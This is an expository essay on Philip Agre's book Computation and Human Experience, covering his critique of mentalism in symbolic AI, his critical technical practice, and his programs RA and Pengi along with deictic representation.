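# Philip Agre's Computation and Human Experience (1997)

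## What the book argues and how it reads technical work

*Computation and Human Experience* (1997) is a book about artificial intelligence research by Philip E. Agre, who trained in the field and came to think it had gone wrong. Agre studied mathematics, moved into computing, and took a doctorate in computer science in 1988 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Parts of the book began as his dissertation research. When it came out, he was at the University of California, San Diego, and regarded himself as a social scientist. Cambridge University Press published the book in *Learning in Doing*, a series of social, cognitive and computational studies. The series also included *Plans and Situated Actions* by Lucy Suchman, whose view of human action Agre largely follows.

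Agre argues that AI keeps running into the same technical problems because its researchers have absorbed a mistaken picture of human beings along with their vocabulary. As a remedy, he proposes a *critical technical practice*, in which researchers examine the field's language, methods and assumptions as part of their everyday technical work.

Agre sets out his argument and its terms in the first three of the book's fourteen chapters, and examines the foundations of computing, down to circuits and clocks, in the next two. In chapters 6 and 7 he builds two tools, a way of storing lines of reasoning so that a program can repeat them with little computation, and a small programming language called Life. Chapter 8 is a critical history of AI research on planning, and in chapters 9 and 10 Agre responds with RA, a program that improvises. Chapters 11 and 12 are about how an agent represents the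 things around it, chapter 13 describes Pengi, a program that plays a video game, and chapter 14 is the conclusion.

Agre wrote for both engineers and for philosophers and social scientists, and warned in the preface that "I will surely satisfy nobody". He also insisted there that the book is "actually a work of AI", an intervention by a member of the field, and much of its argument depends on his being one.

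### The research Agre has in view

Most of the book concerns symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s. A symbolic program stores formal descriptions, such as an expression that a person would read as "block A is on block B", and applies explicit rules to turn them into further descriptions. The machine operates only on the form of the expression, and the programmer supplies the idea that it concerns blocks.

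Agre traces this way of working to the Second World War. Engineers had built servomechanisms, devices that could aim a gun by repeatedly sensing the target's position and pushing the gun toward it. Psychologists noticed that they could describe such a device as pursuing a purpose and anticipating the future. They now had a metaphor (purpose), mathematics to go with it, and a machine that implemented the mathematics, and they began describing people in the same terms.

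The digital computer made the method far more general. In the fourth chapter, *Abstraction and implementation*, Agre observes that a bridge only approximates the engineer's equations, whereas a computer conforms exactly to a mathematical relation between its inputs and outputs. Given enough money for circuits, its designer can realise any finite mathematical structure, but this exact correspondence is guaranteed only within the machine.

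The people in the culture that grew up around these machines believed only what they could build. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, a study of Agre's legacy, Jethro Masís (2014) quotes Agre's remark that computer scientists would "rather get it precise and wrong than vague and right". Agre has more sympathy with this attitude than the remark suggests. In an abridged version of the introduction that he posted online in 1997, he defends building as a way of knowing, comparable to an anthropologist's fieldwork, because people who try to build things find out which of them are possible. But he also says that researchers have to make arbitrary decisions on side issues to get anything to run, and that outsiders tend to notice those decisions first and find the results absurd.

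### Three theses

Agre argues on three levels, with a thesis for each. The *reflexive* thesis, about technical language in general, is that any technical field will run into "predictable forms of trouble" if its members take their own terms to be exact and strictly defined (chapter 2, *Metaphor in practice*). The *substantive* thesis is that AI should replace a family of metaphors centred on thought in the head with one centred on activity in the world. The *technical* thesis supports that change with experience from programming. Agre builds programs, looks at where they go wrong, and traces the difficulties to common assumptions.

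A reader might agree with Agre that AI researchers should examine their language and still doubt that he has found the right replacement for it.

### Mentalism and interactionism

A *generative metaphor* organises a whole field's vocabulary, questions and methods. The term probably comes from Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice, since the book's index gives the same page for both. In the third chapter, *Machinery and dynamics*, Agre describes the generative metaphor of cognitive science as the idea that every human being has an abstract inner space called a mind. In this picture, stimuli or perceptions enter across the mind's boundary, and responses or behaviour leave across it. The mind's contents differ in kind from the things outside, and the brain somehow realises them. Agre calls the understanding of human life that goes with this picture *mentalism*.

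Agre admits to using the word "mentalism" "in an unusually general way", and he counts both behaviourism and cognitivism as mentalist. Behaviourism explained conduct as responses to stimuli and avoided inner processes. Cognitivism, which displaced it and helped to produce AI, explained conduct by inner processes. The two schools disagree about what a scientist may say about the inside, but both divide inside from outside, and even "stimulus" and "response" refer to what crosses that boundary. Agre writes in his autobiographical essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) that he learned to look at rival schools this way from Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. Foucault's advice was to leave the dispute undecided, ask whether the opponents belong to a single intellectual formation, and then ask how that formation arose.

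Mentalism is an illuminating category, but one that includes both sides of psychology's main dispute may include almost anything. Agre complains that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram could find "apparent planfulness in absolutely any phenomenon of human life", and a sceptic might say that he finds mentalism just as easily. His best defence is that his diagnosis can be used to make a prediction. If the division between inside and outside is the mistake, programs should have trouble where they must connect their descriptions with the things they describe, and Agre reports finding this trouble in his own program RA.

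Agre traces mentalism to Descartes. In his account, the founders of computational psychology kept Descartes's ideas that experience is radically inward and that the body and brain are physical objects subject to physical law, but they changed his view of the mind. Descartes held that the mind stood outside physical causation and that mathematics was its favoured object of contemplation. The founders proposed that the mind *is* mathematical, and that its mathematics specifies how the brain operates.

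Hobbes and many later thinkers described thought as machinery, but Agre goes back to Descartes because, he argues, those mechanists could propose only what the crude machines of their day made imaginable. Descartes did not have to say how matter might carry out his rules for thinking, so he could make the rules as elaborate as he liked. The stored-program computer then allowed psychologists to have both the elaborate rules and the mechanism. It also fitted the Cartesian picture suspiciously well, since a computer also has an orderly inside and an outside about which its designer can guarantee very little.

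Agre calls his alternative *interactionism*. It starts from people's involvement with their surroundings and how each influences the other. In the thirteenth chapter, *Pengi*, he describes interactionist metaphors as focusing on "an individual's involvement in a world of familiar activities". He thinks it natural that theorists overlooked this involvement, because the routine background of life works by going unnoticed, and people notice and talk about the occasional problem instead. The explanation comes from Martin Heidegger, and Agre concedes that it may be only a just-so story, but his description of mentalism doesn't depend on it.

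The last pair of terms is *centre and margin*. A metaphor draws attention to some things, which are at its centre, and away from others, which are at its margin. When the mind is pictured as an inner space, reasoning is at the centre and physical action in a particular place is at the margin. This is why Agre chose action as his subject. He calls it "a structurally marginal and problematic topic in AI", and expects the field's difficulties with it to reveal more than its successes with chess or logic.

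### The argument by premises

Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Technical language is unavoidably metaphorical. Agre means by this "language used to investigate phenomena in the world by assimilating them to mathematics".
2. Every metaphor has margins, and people who push a technique far enough will run into them.
3. A community that thinks its language exact will take trouble at the margins for ordinary technical difficulty, and will respond with more technique.
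4. So the trouble will come back in new forms until someone examines the language.

Agre's discussion of the words "true" and "false" in the fifth chapter, *The digital abstraction*, illustrates the first premise. Engineers use these words for the two values in a computer's circuits. Sometimes the words refer only to the arithmetic of 1 and 0. Sometimes they are part of a designer's figurative description of what the machine is doing. And sometimes they imply a psychological theory, which goes back to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, that human reasoning is the calculation of truth values. An engineer can move from one use to another without noticing because the arithmetic stays the same.

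That also gives some support to the third premise. Computing is exact in its circuits, so it is easy to assume that the words are just as exact.

The word "works", a more important case, has a narrow and a broad sense. Take a program that receives descriptions of a starting state and a goal, and returns a list of operations. In the narrow sense, it works if its behaviour meets a formal specification. The vocabulary doesn't affect this. Programmers often test code with nonsense names, and the program would run just as well if its author called the list a "foo". But AI researchers don't gain reputations for programs described in nonsense words. The author says that the program *plans* a shopping trip, so the achievement depends on what "plan" means to people who go shopping. In the broad sense, an AI program works if its operation makes a convincing story in words such as "plan" and "understand",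 and the research community decides whether the story is convincing. The reality that AI researchers struggle with is therefore, in a phrase of Agre's that Masís quotes, "a hybrid of physical reality and discursive construction".

Suppose the program does badly when a shop is closed. A researcher who believes that "plan" means exactly what the specification says will conclude that the specification is incomplete and add to it. That may be enough. But if people don't shop by doing anything much like executing a list, the researcher will have to keep adding to the specification indefinitely, and each addition will look like the solution to a separate technical problem.

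AI researchers knew about this. One of them, Drew McDermott, had warned against "wishful mnemonics", names in a program that overstate what the code does. Agre thinks the warning had little effect because the field rewarded mechanisms that came with a good story. He does not suspect deceit. The loose vocabulary was useful because it let researchers carry a technique from storytelling to medical diagnosis and see the same problem in both.

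### How well the premises hold

Agre grants that any working program contains simplifications and stopgaps that its author can fairly disown, and he calls it hazardous to read programs as if they were sets of philosophical positions. He looks for the commitments in the field's ideas and ways of talking, which a particular program reflects only in part. This seems right, but it means he needs more evidence. The failure of one program shows little, because a stopgap may have caused it, so he has to find the same difficulty in several programs with different stopgaps. He attempts this in his history of planning research. The programs RA and Pengi are not enough by themselves, since Agre worked on both and the way Pengi decides what to do is modelled on RA's.

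Agre says he often heard a blunter reply from engineers, that technical ideas should be judged by whether they work and that their origins are only of historical interest. He answers partly by pointing to the ambiguity just described, since running a program tests it against its specification but doesn't test the story told about it. He also thinks that the usual challenge, to write a better program, is less fair than it sounds. If someone builds a program without plans, colleagues can always say that it does have plans, because they count any orderly behaviour as the result of planning. A critic has to use the field's vocabulary even to disagree with it. Agre also observes that researchers would make claims about knowledge or learning as scientists, then defend them as engineers when someone disputed them.

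Agre's argument is persuasive where AI makes claims about people. It is less so where the aim is simply useful software, yet he extends it to projects that borrow ideas about human beings for "purely technical ends". For those projects he has to rely on practical failure, as he does in the preface when he writes that the falsehood of AI's conceptions of human life "can be discerned in their impracticability". This is a brave claim, because if impracticability is evidence against mentalism, a mentalist program that succeeded would be some evidence for it.

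The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Engineers can abandon a failing method without finding out what was wrong with the metaphor behind it, and Agre himself describes them as ready to drop any philosophical stance that does not work. He also names researchers, including Rodney Brooks, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who were working on broadly similar issues in the mid-1980s with much less philosophy. Examining the language therefore seems helpful but not strictly necessary. Recurring trouble may also have other causes, such as the institutions and military funding that the historian Paul Edwards focused on in a 1996 book. Agre admires that work and says openly that he is moving institutions "to the periphery" to bring out the inner logic of the research.

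That leaves a practical question. Most technical difficulties are just technical difficulties. How is a researcher to recognise one that points to something deeper?

Agre replies in *Conclusion*, the last chapter, that "no finite procedure can make this cycle of diagnosis and revision wholly routine". He thinks the researcher needs a trained awareness of language, and he doubts that "theories" is even the right word for it. The autobiographical essay is more specific. When a proposal seems to rest on a mistaken idea about people, the critic should first work out what harm the mistake ought to do in practice, and then look for that harm in the technical work. If it is there, the critic has learned something and research can go on from a better understanding. If it is not, the critic might ask why people have overlooked it, since vague wording, notation or experimental design can all hide an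 impasse.

The first half of this is a reasonable test, because the critic has to commit to a prediction. The second half undoes much of that commitment, because the critic can always suppose that the trouble is hidden, and Agre doesn't say when to stop looking. So the reflexive thesis seems better as advice on where to look than as a theory that evidence could overturn. Agre would perhaps not mind, since he claims that such analysis can help "to avoid some of the more straightforward impasses".

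Agre also applies this analysis to interactionism, his own approach. Metaphors, he writes, "are not misleading or illogical; they are simply part of life", and the mistake is to forget that one is using them. Interactionism is also a set of metaphors, so it must have margins too, and he says he will diagnose the problems his new language causes as well as those he inherited.

### Agre and the earlier critics

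Prominent critics had challenged AI since the 1960s, and Agre explains in the online introduction how he differs from them. Joseph Weizenbaum, writing in 1976 under the influence of the Frankfurt School of social theory, attacked the culture of programmers and their habit of describing thought in terms of machines. He feared that AI encouraged people to see one another as components of a rationalised society. As Agre reads him, Weizenbaum largely accepted that AI's version of rationality could work in practice, and rejected it on ethical grounds. Agre says he has a moral purpose too, but he doubts that this version of rationality could work.

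The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that symbolic AI could not succeed. Symbolic AI programs depend on formal rules that stand in for ordinary words and sentences. Following Heidegger and Wittgenstein, Dreyfus held that people can use a rule only if they already have a body and a background of tacit understanding, which tell them whether and how the rule applies. A computer has no such background, so it needs further rules for applying its rules, and then rules for those. Terry Winograd, formerly a leading AI researcher, and Fernando Flores extended the argument in 1986 to the many ways language is bound up with a whole way of life. Winograd left AI to research software that helps people work together.

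Agre came to believe that these critics were right about AI's account of human experience. In the preface he says that they were concerned with language and rules, while he is concerned with action, representation and people's relation to their physical surroundings. He differs from them more over what should follow from the criticism. He thinks that Dreyfus and Winograd treated AI as a fixed thing, doomed by its philosophy, and recommended moving wholesale to another theory. Agre regards the field as misguided but potentially valuable, and thinks its internal tensions keep changing it.

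Agre also had a practical reason for staying inside AI. AI researchers mostly found the critics incomprehensible. Agre, who had shared their habit of reading, explains that their training had taught them to treat any description of human life as the specification of a machine, which made Heidegger sound like a mystic. Agre's solution was to make the philosophical point show up as a technical difficulty, which an engineer would have to take seriously. Masís notes that the resulting position can seem ambiguous, since it accepts the field's basic methods while treating all its concepts as products of history.

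A critic working within computing has to use the field's existing methods. In the sixth chapter, *Dependency maintenance*, Agre rules out a clean break, because the field's inherited practices reinforce one another and nobody can become aware of them all at once. He recommends applying the most familiar methods to new ends and studying how they fail. In the ninth chapter, *Running arguments*, he adds that finding questionable assumptions under a technique "does not make the techniques any easier to replace". He therefore started from AI's existing theory of action, in which people act by making plans and carrying them out, and tried to extend it until it failed.

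## Planning, routines and improvised action

When Agre entered AI, the field already had a theory of action, which he traces to psychology in chapter 8. The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that behaviourists could not explain speech or piano playing as a chain in which each movement triggers the next. The movements come too fast, and slips of the tongue show that speakers are preparing words they have not reached yet. Lashley concluded that something in the nervous system had to organise the sequence beforehand, though he could say little about what it was.

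Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon offered a mechanism at the end of the 1950s. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) compared a problem's current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a smaller goal. Agre traces the habit of breaking goals into subgoals to GPS in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), the dissertation behind the book's technical chapters. He says that Miller, Galanter and Pribram took the idea from GPS.

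In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram explained human activity by "Plans", hierarchies of smaller Plans that end in single movements. They thought people retrieve most of their Plans from a stock, and wrote little about how anyone makes a new one. AI researchers concentrated instead on how to construct plans. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built around 1970 to guide a robot, described each action by the conditions it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. It then searched for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. As Agre observes, researchers generally assumed that executing a plan was little more than running a program.

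### One word for two things

Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism that can control the order" of a series of operations. They also proposed, as a scientific hypothesis, that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer". The definition covers almost any orderly behaviour, but the hypothesis is a claim about what is in the head and could be false. Agre found that his colleagues switched between the definition and the hypothesis without noticing. When he denied that people run such programs, they thought he was denying that anything coherent determines the order of people's actions, which sounded to them like behaviourism.

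In the dissertation, Agre argues that orderly, hierarchical behaviour does not show that an agent has a program-like plan in its head. He imagines two agents with the same goal and the same methods for breaking goals into parts. One works out the whole tree of subgoals, down to single movements, before it starts. The other chooses only what to pursue now, and makes its first movement before it has decided what its second subgoal will be. Other things being equal, they make exactly the same movements in the same order. An observer would see a hierarchy in both cases, although only the first agent worked one out in advance.

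In the standard design, a planner decides what to do and a simple executive carries out the plan exactly. This leaves out how people adjust their actions as circumstances change. Agre gives the example of climbing two flights of stairs in Oxford to see a colleague and use the bathroom across from her office. He decided to go to the office first so he wouldn't miss her. When he saw that she was on the phone, he went to the bathroom first instead, since she would be in her office for a while.

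Agre admits that a designer could easily add "the person is on the phone" to the executive's list of reasons for stopping, but the list would never be complete, because almost any fact might be a good reason to change course in some situation. To follow a plan sensibly, the executive would have to be about as intelligent as the planner.

AI researchers knew that blind execution was dangerous, and some had their programs alternate between planning and acting. In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and David Chapman, a fellow student at MIT, compared this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". A planner that resumes after milk has spilled also has to reconstruct how it spilled, since it was not monitoring events. Shorter intervals between bouts of planning would help. Agre concludes that as the interval shrinks to zero, the distinction between planning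 and execution disappears. The agent then continually reconsiders what to do, a process he calls a *running argument*.

Agre and Chapman also objected that making plans is computationally intractable. Chapman had proved that even checking a partly specified plan is intractable unless one assumes, for example, that an action's effects never depend on the situation and that nothing happens except what the agent does. But in his dissertation, submitted a month after his paper with Chapman, Agre gives the proofs much less weight because they concern the worst case, and nobody expects people to solve worst cases by planning. That seems right, so the case against planning rests mostly on change and surprise.

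### Improvised and routine

Agre explains the order in people's activity by their interactions with their surroundings, which plans and other representations may influence but do not determine. The planning view instead attributes that order to the plans people have built and executed. Agre thinks surprises are normal and that people get by through improvising. He also calls the world benign, because he thinks culture and experience have prepared people well enough that, if they stay alert, they need to worry only when they have a specific reason to. On the planning view, the world is hostile, full of difficulties that a rational agent must foresee.

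The dissertation lists things that are rarely worth anticipating, such as which side a refrigerator's handle is on, or how the spatula will be tangled up in the drawer. People look when they get there. Agre accepts that trouble occurs, but he thinks it is rarer than people's talk suggests. He adds that cultures warn their members about dangers that are hard to foresee, and that when they don't, "people get killed". This is plausible for kitchens, but it is hard to judge how far it holds elsewhere, because Agre offers stories but no counts, and he limits his theory to adults acting alone in activities they have already learned.

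Agre argues that routines result from improvisation. Someone who deals afresh with much the same situation every day will usually do much the same thing, so people's days can be alike even if they are always improvising. A driver who weaves around the same potholes each morning has a routine, but may never have decided on one.

The sameness in a routine can also lie in how a person copes with variation. Agre walked from his apartment in Boston's Chinatown to the subway on about 400 mornings over three years, crossing a parking lot where the cars stood differently each day. His routine was to pick out a line through the cars, rather than follow a fixed path, and to change course when a more direct channel appeared. A routine in this sense describes what regularly happens between a person and a place, and nothing in the person's head has to correspond to it.

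Routines also change without anyone revising a plan. One winter Agre began leaving his coat on a file cabinet outside his office. On the first day the door failed to slam behind him, and he found the coat caught in it. On the second day the same thing happened, but he knew immediately what was wrong. On the third he remembered the problem as he turned to go in, and on the fourth he put the coat down well away from the door. Each day the insight came a little earlier in the routine. Agre calls this *backward transfer*, and he wanted a mechanism that would produce it.

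These stories came from notebooks. Agre had begun by collecting examples of real-life planning, and with Chapman he developed a method they called *intermediation*. He wrote down each episode in as much detail as he could remember and invented moderately abstract names for its features. Once, while he was washing the dishes, the silverware kept moving toward the garbage disposal. He called this a "hassle", meaning a small, recurring problem in a routine. After writing it up, he began noticing hassles in other activities without trying to, especially ones similar to those he had already recorded.

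Someone looking for hassles will find them. Agre replies that writing out the details raised endless questions unrelated to what he was looking for, and drove him further from the concepts he had been taught. This is believable, but he also reports that noticing backward transfer speeds it up, so his observing changed what he observed. The notebooks seem useful as a source of ideas but not for judging how common anything is. Agre doesn't claim much more for the stories in the dissertation, writing that "they are not scientific data, they are stories".

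### When people have to think ahead

A train journey with two connections is a harder case for Agre than washing up, because a traveller who decides afresh on each platform may find too late that the last connection has gone. Irreversible steps raise the same difficulty. Someone who discovers that a joint doesn't fit after the glue has set can no longer adjust it.

Agre and Chapman reply that people do use plans, but as one resource among others in deciding what to do. They liken using a plan to following instructions in ordinary language, which takes interpretation. Agre's one-sentence directions to his subway station leave out a detour around a fence, the parking lot, and how to cross a street. The phrase "the hill" is enough because only one hill is visible from the relevant corner. An itinerary presumably works similarly. It lists where to change trains, and the traveller finds the platform,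 notices a delay and asks about the next train.

Agre's account explains well how a traveller uses an itinerary, but somebody also had to compose the itinerary by reasoning about trains that had not left yet. Agre calls plan use "an advanced topic" and says he does not pretend to understand how explicit planning ahead works. He grants that working out subgoals in advance makes sense in a world that is both predictable and unforgiving. He thinks only board games combine the two, though railway timetables seem to come fairly close.

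Agre and Horswill give a fuller answer in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), where they ask why people so seldom face problems of this kind. They define a *lifeworld* as an environment described in terms of the customary activities that go on in it, so a chef and a mechanic in the same kitchen are in different lifeworlds. They also formally define environments, actions, policies and *factorization*, which is roughly the structure that allows an agent to make each decision independently of the others.

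Factorization reduces the number of situations a cook must know how to handle. Suppose a cook has five dishes under way, each of which can be in any of ten states. A cook who had to consider the dishes jointly would need to know what to do in each of 100,000 combinations. If nothing done to one dish affects another, the cook needs to know only what to do in each state of each dish, which is 50 cases, and how to choose which dish to attend to next.

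Real kitchens only approximate this, but Agre and Horswill list many things that help. People do different jobs in different places and at different times. A screwdriver is free again once it has turned a screw, so nobody has to schedule its use. Stove burners and clamps stay committed to a job, but people usually own enough of them. The list also covers irreversible steps. These make decisions interact, they say, so it has to be evident in the lifeworld what must happen first.

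Agre and Horswill also discuss hospitals, where staff cannot see whether a surface is sterile. Staff therefore disinfect every surface periodically, whether or not it needs it, and keep clean tongue depressors in paper wrappers. The same analysis applies to Agre and Horswill's own program, Toast. Versions of Toast that seemed to have very different control structures turned out to share the same one. They differed in how they used the positions or states of objects to keep track of the task.

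This makes the claim that the world is benign much more precise. It also shows that a nurse can improvise safely partly because other people planned, since whoever designed the hospital's procedures was presumably thinking ahead about infection. The analysis therefore supports Agre's view of what individuals do from moment to moment better than it would support a claim that planning is marginal to human life.

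### How a running argument works

Deciding what to do again many times a second seems to require a lot of computation. Agre's solution is *dependency maintenance*, a technique from the 1970s that other researchers had used mainly to help programs backtrack from mistakes. The program stores each conclusion with the reasons for it, and reinstates the conclusion whenever those reasons hold again.

Agre wrote his rules in a language called Life, which began in a project at Atari to animate the fable of the boy who cried wolf. One rule amounts to "so long as anyone sees the wolf, that person rings the warning bells".

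1. On Monday the shepherd sees the wolf. The program matches this fact to the rule and concludes that the shepherd rings the bells. The rule has *fired*.
2. The program records the rule and the fact as its reasons for the conclusion.
3. The record then acts as a logic gate, which keeps the conclusion in force for as long as both reasons are. When the wolf leaves, the conclusion lapses.
4. On Tuesday the wolf comes back, and the gate restores the conclusion without any matching of rules to facts.

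Many such gates form a network that connects perceptions to actions. With suitable parallel hardware, the time the network takes to settle would depend on the length of its longest chain of reasoning, not the number of chains.

The records also generalise a little because, in Agre's slogan, "There are fewer reasons than causes." In his example, Thomas is longing for a beer at the end of a winter workday, looks out of the window and is surprised to find it dark. He works out that late afternoon in winter counts as night. Thirst made him look, but it is not a reason for his conclusion, so it is not in the record. On Saturday afternoon, he therefore thinks of his night-time gear while dressing to go running, before he gets outside. Backward transfer has the same explanation. The reasons for moving the coat already held before the door failed to close, so the thought of moving it could come earlier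 the next time.

The program chooses among actions using an idea that Agre adapted from Jon Doyle, another AI researcher. Rules only propose actions, and a central rule adopts any proposal unless an objection to it stands. An objection is itself a proposal, so a further objection can defeat it. If one rule proposes moving the hand left and another produces an objection because the move would bump a tower, the hand stays where it is unless a further objection defeats that one. Each decision lasts for one tick of the program's clock. The program decides everything again on the next tick, but little has usually changed, so the network has little to update.

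In Agre's account, a proposed action goes ahead unless there is an objection. His example is jumping off a cliff. If you propose it and there are no objections, you jump. This suits familiar activities, where past experience supplies the objections. It looks much riskier when an action is both new and irreversible.

### RA and its blocks

RA, which the dissertation calls the running argument system, applies these ideas in a *blocks world*, a standard AI test bed. Agre's has a table, a hand and four blocks labelled A to D. He chose it because he could write the simulation and graphics in about an hour, but came to think it "about the worst domain I could have chosen".

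In one demonstration, Agre has RA put B on C, then do it again from the same starting position. The first time, RA has no records to use and fires many rules. The second time, it does the same things much faster. The network is still very active, but almost no rules fire.

The rules can be quite specific. If the hand is touching two blocks at once, one rule proposes centring it on the block RA is about to grasp. Another rule objects if something is resting on that block, because centring the hand would push that object off. Agre accumulated several dozen such arguments over several months, partly by letting friends watch RA and trying to turn their complaints into rules. RA was still not very good at getting around obstacles or working in tight spaces.

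Repeating a task from an identical position is about the easiest test of this kind of memory, and what carries over to a different task matters more. RA can reuse any piece of reasoning whose reasons recur, so a conclusion about B may help in another task that involves B. But the network has no variables. A rule can refer to any block, but each firing leaves a record about particular blocks. What RA has recorded specifically about putting B on C therefore doesn't help it put A on D, though a person would consider it the same job. RA has to fire the rules again and build a nearly identical piece of network.

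Agre later identified a deeper fault in RA, which also concerns names. In the blocks world, blocks conventionally have their names written on them, so the program's symbols are already attached to the right objects, and RA never has to look at a block and work out which one it is. Agre had removed the plan from his program but kept this assumption, which he and Chapman also criticize in plans. They point out that an instruction to put A on B is easy to execute if everything has a bar code, but that it often takes work to tell apart the luggage in an airport or the cars in a parking lot.

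## Deictic representation and the program Pengi

In chapters 11 to 13, Agre opposes the way AI researchers usually matched a program's symbols to objects. They relied on perception to do the matching and keep an internal description of the world up to date, and the rest of the program would reason from it.

### The world in the head

In the eleventh chapter, *Representation and indexicality*, Agre starts from the fact that actions are about things. To properly describe a person picking up a cup, one has to mention the cup. AI researchers explained this by saying the person has a mental representation of it. Agre accepts that people use representations, including cookbooks, billboards and inner speech, but he doubts the more specific theory that knowing about the world means having a model of it in the head.

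This theory was hard to argue with because the word "model" was as flexible as "plan". Agre says in his autobiographical essay that "model" had several precise meanings in programming, but that researchers could stretch it to cover any alternative. His dissertation gives a version specific enough to dispute. Agre writes that a conventional program for playing a video game would give every object that matters a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and keep a symbolic record of its properties. The program would update these records during the game and choose its moves by simulating their effects in the model.

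A model like this describes the world from no particular place or time. But words such as "here", "now" and "I" refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when, a property called *indexicality*. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, an episode of Brian Marick's podcast, Chapman gives the example of a newsreader saying "and now this!", which refers to whichever advertisement comes next.

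An agent that has to act needs words like "I" and "now", though a model can do without them. In his dissertation, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), Chapman imagines a car coming straight at you. You know a general rule about what any agent should do when a car is coming at it. You apply the rule to car C0786, agent A7787 and time 34558, and deduce that A7787 should move sideways at time 34559. This deduction helps you only if something also connects A7787 with your own legs and 34559 with the next moment.

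Some of Agre's colleagues asked why he didn't just add a symbol for "I" to ordinary logic. Agre replied that "expressive power is over-rated." Such a symbol is easy to write down, but it doesn't explain how an agent stays connected to the things its symbols are about.

### Entities and aspects

Agre's alternative is *deictic representation*, named after the linguists' term for pointing words such as "this". It picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. A conventional representation, which Agre calls objective, might record that BEE-34 is at certain coordinates on the screen. A deictic one might refer to the-bee-that-is-chasing-me. If that bee turns away and another starts chasing the agent, the second bee takes over the role and the agent can respond to it in the same way.

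Agre calls such a role, for example the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, an *entity*. A state of affairs involving an entity, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, is an *aspect*. An entity need not be an object, since the-direction-I-am-headed-in also counts. The hyphens show that the names are only labels for the theorist's convenience. The agent needs no separate symbols for "I" or "cup".

A particular cup is the-cup-I-am-drinking-from because of a causal relationship between the cup and the drinker. While Agre writes, he keeps his tea on a coaster to his left, looks at it as he reaches for it, and puts it back in the same place. These habits maintain the relationship. Sometimes maintaining it takes more work, as when someone brings a round of drinks to the table and has to remember whose glass is whose.

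Deictic representation would solve a problem with Agre's earlier program RA, which could not use its records about putting block B on block C when it had to put A on D. If you know what to do when the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, you can do it with Tuesday's cup as well as Monday's, because the representation doesn't distinguish them. Agre conjectures that most, and perhaps all, transfer of reasoning between situations works this way.

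The same object can also have two roles. Agre once put his coffee mug on a newspaper to stop it blowing away, then picked the mug up to drink, and the paper started to blow away again. A friend of his used the office water cooler both to drink and to wet his nose, which was dry from snorting cocaine. After the cooler was moved, he remembered its new location whenever he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old one when his nose was dry. Agre thinks such mistakes happen because people keep track of roles. The water cooler story fits this explanation well, but the mug story could equally be ordinary absent-mindedness.

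Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and actions *intentionality*, and Agre considers it more fundamental than indexicality. His approach draws heavily on Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which starts from everyday activities instead of scientific knowledge. Heidegger argues that people ordinarily encounter things as equipment for what they are doing, and Agre says this analysis influenced deictic representation. He takes from it the idea that dealing with things comes first and that representing them is part of this. In the summary of chapter 11, he says that chapter 12 will treat the most basic representations as facets of "particular time-extended patterns of interaction" with the world. An engineer can use the idea without deciding whether objects exist independently of anyone's purposes, which Agre treats as a separate question.

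### How Pengi plays

Chapman wrote most of Pengi, and Agre helped in the later stages. The program plays Pengo, an arcade game that Chapman recreated from memory. The player controls a penguin among ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can kill bees only by kicking ice cubes at them. The bees tend to head for the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so any detailed plan of attack soon goes out of date.

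Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system offers about twenty operators, an idea Chapman and Agre adapted from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman. For example, one operator finds a moving object, and another tests whether the space between two objects is empty. Most operators use *markers*, of which Pengi has six. Markers work like fingers resting on places in the image, and they move with whatever is under them.

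Agre reports that the central system is a network of "several hundred gates". It takes in the operators' results and outputs requests to the visual system, along with three bits that set the joystick and the kick button. The gates have no memory. They receive the results from the current clock tick and the previous one, and Pengi retains anything else about the game in the positions of its markers.

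Agre traces one attack through the circuitry. The ice cube is to the right of the penguin and slightly higher, with the bee beyond it.

1. On the first tick of the game, an operator puts marker 0 on the penguin, where it stays.
2. Marker 2 keeps jumping between moving objects near the penguin. If it lands on a bee that is closer than the bee under marker 1, marker 1 jumps there too. Marker 1 therefore shows which bee Pengi is attacking or avoiding.
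3. Marker 3 tries nearby ice cubes. A cube is suitable if it is stationary, if the space between it and the bee is empty, and if the bee is not both closer to it than the penguin is and heading toward it.
4. The visual system supplies the directions between penguin, cube and bee, and a circuit proposes moving up.
5. When the penguin is level with the cube, that proposal lapses and another circuit proposes moving right.
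6. When the penguin is next to the cube, a third circuit proposes kicking it.

The steps happen in this order only because each move changes which conditions are true. The network keeps checking whether the bee is still in line and whether another bee is more dangerous. If the bee flies off, the attack stops. Circuits settle conflicts with the scheme of proposals and objections that Agre used in RA.

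Pengi's best trick takes two kicks. If no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin can kick one so that it stops against another cube and is then in line with the bee. The penguin then goes around behind the cube it kicked and kicks it at the bee. The second kick doesn't depend on any record of the first, although the sequence looks very much like a plan. Pengi kicks the cube because it is now in line with a bee, and would do so however the cube had got there.

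Chapman and Agre did have to foresee that the trick would work. Agre accepts this, and says that Pengi looks ahead partly because its designers understood the game. Pengi also uses its visual operators to check where a cube would end up if the penguin kicked it. So Pengi shows that an agent can carry out a clever sequence without a plan for it, but not how an agent might come up with the sequence.

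Agre wrote that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time. Chapman told Marick that it could track more moving objects than people can, but that a reasonably competent person would play much better overall because it had so few tactics. He and Agre meant to add more, but Agre had to finish his dissertation and Chapman wanted to take the research in another direction.

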